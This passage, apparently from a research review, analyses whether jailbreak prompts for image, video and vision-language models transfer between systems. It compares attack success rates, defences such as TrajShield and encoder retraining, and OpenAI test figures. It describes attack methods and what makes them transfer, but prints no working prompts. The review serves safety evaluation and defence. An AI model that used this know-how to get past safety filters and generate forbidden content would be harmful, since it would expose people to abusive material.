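The results only partly fit the pattern we would expect if the encoder alone determined whether attacks transfer. CLIP-tuned strings would then work well on SDXL, less well on Stable Diffusion 3, and poorly on FLUX and Open-Sora. But Chin and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell's prompts worked 98–100% of the time on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, with no drop on FLUX.

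*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects on FLUX. It compared several attacks with the original wording of 109 nudity requests and 235 violence requests. The table shows success rates on the unmodified generator.

| Attack on FLUX | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 44% | 66% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 40% | 76% |
| Ring-A-Bell Union | 65% | 82% |
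| Reason2Attack (fluent rewrites) | 68% | 72% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100% | 87% |

Ring-A-Bell did no better than the original wording for nudity but about ten points better for violence. Its Union version did better on both, although it combines several strings for each request and so gets extra tries. UnlearnDiffAtk tunes its prompts on FLUX itself and succeeded on every nudity request. Optimised prompts can therefore work on a generator that relies on T5, and the difficulty seems to be moving strings from CLIP to T5.

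Jiang, Fan and colleagues looked for the cause in the encoders' vocabularies. They took 50 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was nude, averaged the difference between the encodings in each pair, and searched each vocabulary for the words closest to this average. The five closest in CLIP's vocabulary were all words for nudity or partial undress, while those in T5's were unrelated words such as "matter", "taking" and "leader". They conclude that CLIP represents the meaning of single words, but T5's encodings depend on the whole sentence.

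This explains why Ring-A-Bell's search would be hard to repeat on T5, but it is less useful for predicting whether a finished string will transfer. A string tuned on CLIP may still contain fragments that T5 associates with nudity, and FLUX receives CLIP's summary as well. The vocabulary check also can't explain why the same attack helped with violence.

The FLUX results probably conflict more because of the prompts chosen than because of the encoder, since Chin and colleagues replayed only part of Ring-A-Bell's published set. They also normally allow three images per prompt, but three independent tries with a 40% success rate would raise it to only 78%, so extra tries alone would not explain the gap.

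Results for Stable Diffusion 3 vary almost as much. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, found that Ring-A-Bell prompts worked 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 38% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The percentages imply different prompt sets, with 107 prompts on the older model and 79 on the newer one. The MMA-Diffusion results are easier to compare because they are consistent with 1,000 prompts on each model, and success fell from 93% to 43%. The newer model still has CLIP, but its generator and training data are different, and either difference could explain the drop.

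Open-Sora's T5 encoder might explain why Ring-A-Bell's strings did badly on that model, but fluent rewrites did no better, so the encoder is probably not the whole reason. The Ring-A-Bell tests on HunyuanVideo did not include plain versions of the same requests for comparison. Testing CLIP-tuned strings on Wan would settle the question, but the research includes no such test.

### What happens when only the encoder changes?

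Farashah and colleagues retrained only the generator's text encoder. They paired prompts for nude pictures with similar prompts for clothed people. A second model learned to tell the encodings of the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. The training used 250 pairs and took five seconds.

The idea rests on a simple limit:

chance of nudity from nude prompts ≤ chance of nudity from harmless prompts + D

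Here D is the largest gap that any classifier in a broad family can find between the two sets of encodings. If D is zero, the generator has no information it could use to treat nude prompts differently. The limit applies to the kinds of prompts used to calculate D, but an attack string could have an encoding unlike those in either set. Only an experiment can show whether the defence stops such an attack.

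The defence stopped most attacks. Average success across three sets of attack prompts fell from 93% to 1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 43% to 7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The retrained encoders also lowered attack success on FLUX without further training, so a defence can transfer through shared encoders.

This shows that changing the encoder alone can make an attack fail, but not that sharing an encoder makes attacks transfer, because the new encoder removes nudity from what it passes to the generator, however the request is worded. Changing other parts can work nearly as well. GLoCE, which adds small modules to the image-making part of Stable Diffusion 1.4, reduced the average attack success rate to 3%.

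A better test would change the prompt's encoding without removing the concept. Stable Diffusion 3 can run without T5, so a tester could send it the same CLIP-tuned strings and plain requests with T5 on and off. If the strings outperformed plain requests by a much wider margin with T5 off, that would be good evidence for the encoder explanation.

### Can the generator depict what the prompt describes?

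A system may look safe because its generator isn't good enough to produce the harmful content. Miao and colleagues proposed this after testing temporal risk, their category for harmful sequences. The table shows the percentage of videos judged unsafe in that category for four systems from their main test and seven they added later.

| System | GPT-4 | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Pika | 81.3% | 90.6% |
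| Vidu | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| Ying | 55.0% | 45.5% |
| Kling | 49.0% | 54.3% |
| Gen3 | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Gen2 | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Open-Sora 1.0 | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One prompt described a kindly god who turns into a demon. Pika's video showed the transformation, while those from Gen2, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora 1.1 showed only the demon. Miao and colleagues conclude that Pika was better at depicting continuous change and that the other models couldn't produce the sequence that would have made the video harmful.

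The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Open-Sora 1.1. It had no filters, yet people judged only about 3% of its temporal-risk videos unsafe. They judged 95% of its violence videos unsafe, so the model could make harmful videos. Clip length can't explain the low temporal-risk rate either, because Open-Sora's clips were much longer than Pika's.

Open-Sora 1.1 also produced unsafe videos less often when the request was less direct. GPT-4 judged 49% of its videos unsafe for openly pornographic prompts but only 20% for suggestive ones. The researchers think it missed the implied meaning. Version 1.2 didn't have this problem, with 51% judged unsafe for pornographic prompts and 54% for suggestive ones. That looks like progress in understanding, but the progress wasn't steady, since version 1.0 had scored 34% on suggestive prompts, higher than version 1.1.

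The capability explanation is still a conjecture, because Miao and colleagues infer Pika's superior ability largely from the same kind of video that led to its high risk score. Gen3 doesn't fit the explanation easily, since it is the successor to Gen2 but had a temporal-risk score of only about 12%. Its filters may have caught more, or it may have been no better at these particular sequences.

Testers could test this explanation by asking each generator for harmless sequences of the same form, such as a caterpillar turning into a butterfly, and counting how often it shows the whole change. If the explanation is right, generators that do well on these sequences should have higher temporal-risk scores when none of the generators has a filter.

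TEAR's lower score on Ray 2 and the many safe videos that CogVideoX made from attack prompts both fit the explanation. But they don't rule out other causes, because these systems differ from others in many ways, including training and clip length.

If the explanation is right, better generators will be less safe unless their safeguards improve too. Suppose that 60% of temporal attack prompts pass the input filter and 80% of harmful videos pass the output filter. If the generator depicts the harmful sequence 5% of the time, the attack succeeds 2.4% of the time. If a new version depicts it 80% of the time behind the same filters, the same attack succeeds about 38% of the time.

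The change would be harder to predict for attacks that don't rely on a sequence. A better generator may draw clearer pictures, which an output filter can recognise more easily. It may also follow plain requests better, so an attack adds less. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data too. MMA-Diffusion's prompts worked less than half as often on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as on version 1.4, even though the newer model is much more capable.

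### Do the models represent things in the same way?

Two generators may also share a weakness because they learned from similar data. For example, if both associate a certain lighting style with violence, a prompt that uses the style might work on both, even if they have different text encoders. VEIL relies on such associations, and He and colleagues call TEAR's high transfer rates evidence of a shared weakness. Neither study compares the generators' internal workings.

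The most careful comparison involves vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and answer in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) adjusted the pixels of an input picture until a model answered harmful requests. They used more than 40 models, including 18 they trained themselves so that they could change one part of a model or its training at a time.

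The attack images always worked on the model they were made for. Images made using a single model failed on models with a different design or different training, even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image tuned on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on others.

The researchers then found only partial transfer even between nearly identical models. They tested four that had the same starting weights and training data, except that three were also trained on one or two additional datasets. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. An image tuned on the first model raised the score on the other three from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the first.

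More training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image tuned on a model after one pass through the data had less and less effect on that model as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. In another pair, both models started from the same weights, but one went through a preliminary stage that trained only the connection between its image encoder and its language model. The attack didn't transfer to that model at all.

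Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer by tuning an image on eight models "highly similar" to the target. This worked for every target they tried except the model with the preliminary stage. They suspect that how a model passes visual information to its language part matters, but they admit that they have no precise definition of "highly similar".

In this study, a shared picture reader wasn't enough for attacks to transfer, so a shared CLIP encoder may not be enough for image generators either. Chin and colleagues' results are roughly similar, since only 13–63% of prompts transferred between copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different safeguards.

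The comparison has limits, because an attacker has far more freedom with pixels than with words. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can form about 10¹⁰⁴ strings, while the pictures in the study had about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible versions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this freedom lets a search find solutions that work only on the attacked model. A fluent prompt has to make sense as language, which may make it more likely to exploit weaknesses that many models share. That would help explain why readable prompts often transfer better, but nobody has tested this explanation on image or video generators.

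### Can similarity predict transfer?

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes a way to measure similarity between language models. Both models process the same set of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers find the other prompts that each model places nearest to it, then compare the two lists:

similarity = number of neighbours on both lists ÷ number of neighbours on either list

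If each model lists ten neighbours for a prompt and six appear on both lists, the lists contain 14 different prompts and the similarity is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. The hypothesis is that attacks transfer more often between models with higher similarity. The measure works even if the models' encodings have different lengths, so researchers could apply it to CLIP and T5. The vocabulary check on FLUX was a crude version of this comparison for a single concept.

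The hypothesis concerns language models, and similarity alone can't explain some results on image generators. Model A is as similar to model B as B is to A, but attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, attacked four generators that fill in part of an existing picture. They altered the input picture and kept the harmless prompt unchanged. The table shows the percentage of 50 attacks that produced sexual content, averaged over two automatic judges.

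| Found on | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61 | 45 | 47 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42 | 58 | 46 | 53 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 16 | 13 | 40 | 35 |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 40 |

Attacks from Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked 61% of the time on Kandinsky 2.2, but only 11% worked in the other direction. The Stable Diffusion attacks also worked better on Kandinsky 2.2 than attacks made for it, which suggests that Stable Diffusion produced stronger attacks. The researchers think attacks carry over more easily from Stable Diffusion because Kandinsky includes parts derived from it, but they didn't test this by changing those parts. The study also lacks results for unaltered pictures, so some of the successes may be false alarms.

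The method used to search for an attack can affect transfer as much as the choice of models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of altering pictures to fool ResNet-50, a model that names the object in a picture. Pictures altered with a basic method fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, a model of a similar type, 36.5% of the time and ViT, which has a different design, only 7.5%. Pictures altered with a method called GRA fooled the three models 97.5%, 84.6% and 46.3% of the time, respectively.

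Attacks therefore transferred better to the more similar model, but a better search raised success on ViT sixfold with the same models. In tests on image classifiers, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the input picture could transfer, while changes made directly to a model's internal numbers almost never did. Ring-A-Bell falls between the two because it sends the target ordinary text but chooses that text to match the internal numbers of one encoder.

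## Can test results from one system stand in for tests of another?

No measure of similarity yet predicts which prompts that work on one image or video generator will also work on another. A tester who has attacked system A and wants to know about system B therefore still has to test B, and the easiest test is to rerun the prompts that worked on A.

### What a replay can prove

If a replayed prompt produces a picture on B, and someone confirms that the picture breaks B's rules, then B has a weakness for its developer to fix. This is true however the tester chose the prompt, however many other prompts failed, and even if a plain prompt would have worked too.

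A failed replay proves much less, as Xie and colleagues' tests on image services show. Of 100 prompts tuned on Seedream, 57 worked on GPT-Image-2 and 43 failed, while a fresh attack on GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 95 requests. If both tests used the same requests, the fresh attack succeeded on at least 38 of the 43 where the replay had failed:

95 − 57 = 38

A tester who took those 43 failures as signs of safety would have been wrong at least 88% of the time.

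Replaying a larger set of old prompts still doesn't show how vulnerable a model is to new attacks. None of the 2,048 DREAM prompts that Kharlapenko and colleagues replayed on GPT-Image-2 worked, which puts the success rate for prompts of that kind below about 0.2%. But their own attack, run afresh on the same model, succeeded on 3% to 31% of prompts, depending on the content. Some replayed prompts also fail by chance, since only about a quarter of CRACK's successful prompts worked a second time on DALL·E 3 itself.

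### Where old prompts are useful

Attack prompts found on one system make a good first test of another. Trying each one can take as little as one generation, and if many of them work, the developer can fix the obvious gaps before searching for new attacks.

Shared prompts are also well suited to checking a system after an update. OpenAI sent the same prompts to Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, so it could use McNemar's test, which takes only the prompts whose outcomes differed and checks whether they lean one way more than chance would explain. The share of prompts that ended in an acceptable picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, and the share blocked fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. Both changes were statistically significant, but a separate drop in forbidden images was not. Comparing two different sets of a few thousand prompts would probably have missed changes this small.

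The results for single categories are less certain. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, of which one produced a forbidden image on Images 2.0 and none did on Images 2.5. Zero out of 39 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. OpenAI limits its findings to this fixed set and the configurations it tested.

A fixed set of test prompts also becomes less informative if developers use it to improve their filters. They can block the prompts that got through, and the score will rise even if new prompts get through as often as before. For Sora 2, OpenAI used red-teamers' findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds, and built its safety test from red-team prompts. It doesn't say whether the test included prompts that had been used to adjust the filters.

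### Why they can't certify or rank systems

Two tests can give the same system different scores. In OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, 27 of 3,112 generations (0.87%) were forbidden images that both the prompt check and the image check had missed. In the card for Images 2.5, less than five months later, the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the prompts, the grader or the safeguards. Images 2.5 scored 1.09% in the second card, so it looks worse than Images 2.0 when compared with the first card's 0.87%, but it looks better in OpenAI's side-by-side test.

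Large differences can remain even when final scores are identical. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts in the standard mode of Images 2.0 and in its thinking mode, which reasons about a request before generating an image. OpenAI repeated prompts in thinking mode to collect enough forbidden images to measure.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images, before any blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
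| Forbidden images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden images caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images than standard mode, which OpenAI attributes to training that turns hostile requests into safe ones. But the checks missed about three times as large a share of the forbidden images it did produce, so the two differences almost cancelled out. A tester who had measured the checks only in standard mode would have overestimated how well they worked in thinking mode, even though both modes are part of the same product.

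Rankings of video systems also vary between studies. Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that Sora 2 was the commercial service least likely to produce unsafe videos from benchmark prompts, at 30% and 33%. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent 700 plain prompts from the same benchmark to six services for *TrajShield*, a paper about a defence for video systems. Sora 2 had the highest unsafe rate, at 91%, 20 points above the next service. It produced unsafe videos for 92% of the prompts about public figures, although OpenAI launched it without support for making videos of public figures from text. Human reviewers in that study agreed closely with the automatic judge, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the difference between studies. The teams may have used different versions of Sora 2, accessed it by different routes, or counted different things as unsafe.

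### Does past success form a playbook?

Chin and colleagues argue that the successful attacks ICER stores can guide attacks on new defences, and they recommend using attacks from open models as a cheap way to evaluate commercial systems. If they are right, attacking one system would speed up the next attack even where no finished prompt works on both.

Chin and colleagues' fairest test ran ICER with and without the store, allowing five rewrites per request and one pass through the nudity requests. Without the store, the language model saw the same three examples every time. The store raised the success rate in all twelve comparisons (six safeguarded models, each with two ways of rewriting), by 1.9 to 9.0 percentage points and 5.6 on average. For example, when ICER lengthened the prompts for ESD, adding the store raised success from 15.2% to 24.3%. The paper describes the gains as 5 to 15.7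 points, which doesn't match its table.

Another of their comparisons found 15.2% success on ESD without the store and 48.7% with it, but this difference doesn't measure the store's effect alone. The lower figure matches the one-pass test, while the runs with the store lasted 2,000 iterations and retried failed requests, with up to 30 rewrites each. The one-pass test accounts for 9 of the 33 points. The other 24 could come from the fuller store, the many extra tries, or both.

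The evidence that the store adds variety is stronger. A language model sorted successful prompts by strategy and found that 124 of the 152 written without the store used the same strategy. With the store, the most common strategy accounted for only a third of successful prompts. The store also took time to help, and for nudity it trailed the fixed examples for about the first 140 iterations.

Each run targeted one system and started from three examples that contained no attack knowledge. Chin and colleagues never started a run on one model with the store from another, so their claim that the playbook transfers to new defences is untested.

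Their closest experiment to a transfer test replaced harmless starting examples with handwritten attacks. This raised success from 9.0% to 14.8% on ESD, but only from 1.9% to 3.2% on the better-protected AdvUnlearn. So attack examples that didn't come from a search on the target can help, but perhaps not much on better-protected models, where help is most needed. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues moved a trained attacker from Veo 2 to four other video services, it kept between 13% and 71% of its gain.

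The researchers could easily test this directly. They could fill a store with examples that succeeded on ESD, then attack Receler twice with the same number of tries, once using that store and once using the usual three examples. A third run, using a store of fluent rewrites that failed on ESD, would show whether past success matters or whether any varied set of examples would work as well.

### What OpenAI reuses for video

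For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI reused safeguards from DALL·E and GPT-4o's image generator and added others for video, but it doesn't mention reusing image test prompts. When OpenAI tested the filters with red-team prompts, the share of unsafe material they caught ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. They let through 94.6% to 99.1% of permitted material.

Some of this testing was specific to Sora, since it included audio transcripts and a separate category for sexual content that uses a real person's likeness. But OpenAI gives no separate results for harmful speech or for harm that arises only from a sequence of events, so its figures don't show how well the filters would handle a temporal attack such as TEAR.

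Image tests couldn't fully replace video tests even if every prompt carried over, because the rules for video are stricter, as OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* also mentions. A scene that was acceptable in an image test may be forbidden in video, so a tester would have to relabel the results as well as rerun the prompts.

### Do fixes carry over?

A developer can copy a finished safeguard to another generator or repeat the procedure that produced it, just as an attacker can reuse a prompt or search for a new one. Copying sometimes fails. *ForceForget* (2026) presents a safety add-on for Stable Diffusion that doesn't fit FLUX, because FLUX connects text and image differently. The researchers retrained the add-on even for SDXL.

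A safeguard that can be adapted to another generator may still not make it safer. When Xue and colleagues adapted ESD to newer generators, the share of I2P prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture in ten tries fell from 78% to 65% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but rose from 54% to 58% on FLUX. The share of all FLUX pictures that were unsafe fell slightly, from 25% to 23%, so whether ESD appears to help on FLUX depends on whether one counts unsafe pictures or prompts that produce any unsafe picture in ten tries.

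Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, had more success with a fix that they learned on a language model and moved to image generators. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts that described nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe, and averaged the difference between the language model's encodings:

safety direction = average of (safe encoding − unsafe encoding)

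To translate this direction for a generator's text encoder, they compared how the two models encoded 27,000 harmless texts. They then added the translated direction to the encoding of every prompt:

steered encoding = original encoding + strength × translated direction

The table shows the percentage of I2P prompts that produced an unsafe picture, according to NudeNet or Q16. The last two columns use a direction from the language model Llama 3.1, translated either by regression or by a rigid rotation.

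| Generator | Unmodified | Random direction | Direction learned on the generator itself | From Llama, regression | From Llama, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 30.7 | 28.1 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 28.6 | 29.9 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 22.2 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 0.2 |

With regression, the borrowed direction came within three points of one learned on the generator itself. Rotation lowered the rates further but damaged the images more. On Z-Image-Turbo, the images' measured distance from a reference set rose from 31.7 to 73.5, so the 0.2% rate is partly due to the generator no longer producing proper images.

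The FLUX results are the most convincing because a random direction changed little there. On the other two generators, a random direction removed 13 to 16 points, compared with 20 to 21 for the borrowed one, so part of the improvement may come from any disturbance to the generator. Poppi and colleagues also used a lower strength for Z-Image-Turbo than for the others, so a developer would still need to tune the fix on each target generator.

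The experiment's measure is called an attack success rate, but most I2P prompts are undisguised. The experiment shows that a fix can move between models, but it does not show that the fix withstands attacks after the move.

The video result is harder to interpret. Poppi and colleagues report that the share of unsafe videos from Wan 2.2 fell from about 75% to 7% on 286 prompts. But the 75% comes from steering the generator towards unsafe content, with a strength of −3, so the improvement over the unmodified generator is probably smaller. They give no figure for the unmodified generator in the text.

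TrajShield, by Zou and colleagues, changes only the prompt, so it doesn't need to be fitted to each generator. A language model separates the scene from the action and predicts a likely beginning, middle and end. The model scores each stage on whether it is harmful, escalates from the one before and is heading towards harm. If a score is too high, the model rewrites the action from that stage and keeps the scene. The table shows the percentage of the 700 plain prompts that still produced an unsafe video. Zou and colleagues tested the simpler defences in the middle columns on only three systems.

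| System | No added defence | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Ordinary rewriting | TrajShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3 | 58.7 | 34.6 | 42.2 | 16.0 |
| Sora 2 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 20.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9 | – | – | – | 18.1 |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4 | – | – | – | 17.6 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9 | – | – | – | 18.3 |

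With TrajShield, 16% to 21% of attack prompts still worked on each system, so its results transferred well. The simpler defences were less predictable. Ordinary rewriting stopped more attacks than the classifier on Pixverse and Sora but fewer on Veo, so a developer who chose between them by testing on Pixverse would have picked the worse one for Veo. TrajShield's results also depend on which language model rewrites the prompts. Across five models tested on Kling, the share of gore prompts that still worked ranged from 16% to 42%.

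TrajShield also reduced the success rates of Ring-A-Bell, DACA, SceneSplit and SPARK (the later name for VEIL) to between about 6% and 21%. Zou and colleagues don't say whether the attacks could adapt to it. If the tests only replayed existing attack prompts, a new search for prompts against TrajShield might succeed much more often. This applies especially to SceneSplit, because much of its success on Veo 2 came from feedback from the target.

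### What a transfer study should report

Readers can judge what a transfer result means for another system only if the researchers report:

- the version of each system, the date of each test and whether they used an app or a developer interface
- how they chose the prompts they replayed, and whether those prompts had worked once or repeatedly on the source
- how plain versions of the same requests did on every target, with as many tries as the attack had
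- separate results for replay and re-run, and for replaying the prompts on the source
- the number of rewrites and generations per prompt, and how many had to succeed
- for each type of content, how many attempts ended in a refusal, a harmless output, a blocked output or a success
- the number of prompts behind each percentage, with an interval

None of the replay tests of ICER, TYPO, TEAR and the metaphor attack meets every item on the list. OpenAI's cards come closest on stages and categories, but they leave out intervals, and the card for Images 2.5 also leaves out the number of prompts.

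Many studies would also need more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 30%, a researcher needs about 350 prompts per system if each system gets its own set. Sending the same prompts to both usually reduces that number.

### Who should have access to the prompts?

Chin and colleagues published ICER's code but share the collected prompts only on request, because each prompt is a finished attack on a known weakness. Pasting a prompt takes no skill, and their replay suggests that some would work on systems they never attacked directly. Withholding the prompts gives only partial protection, because a moderately skilled attacker could use the code to make new ones. ICER needs six to eight minutes per prompt and about 20 GB of graphics memory. The paper also prints several complete prompts as examples.

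Restricting access also keeps the prompts useful as a test for longer. Once a set is public, a developer can block its prompts one by one or accidentally train a filter on them, and later scores will look better than they should.

When test prompts aren't published, outsiders can't check the results. OpenAI's cards don't include them, so nobody else can find out why Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in one card and 1.64% in the other. Anyone who wanted to add the plain-prompt baseline missing from ICER's replay would first have to ask Chin and colleagues for the prompts.

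Researchers could reduce this problem without publishing any attack text by releasing a table with one row per prompt, giving the type of content, the systems and dates, the number of tries, the stage at which each try ended and the judge's verdict. Others could then calculate transfer rates, overlaps and intervals. Such a table would have shown what happened to ICER's 24 missing prompts. Only people who wanted to rerun the prompts or check the judge would need the text and pictures. Sharing those on request works only while someone is there to answer, and a research team may move on, so it would be safer to keep them at an institution that vets applicants.
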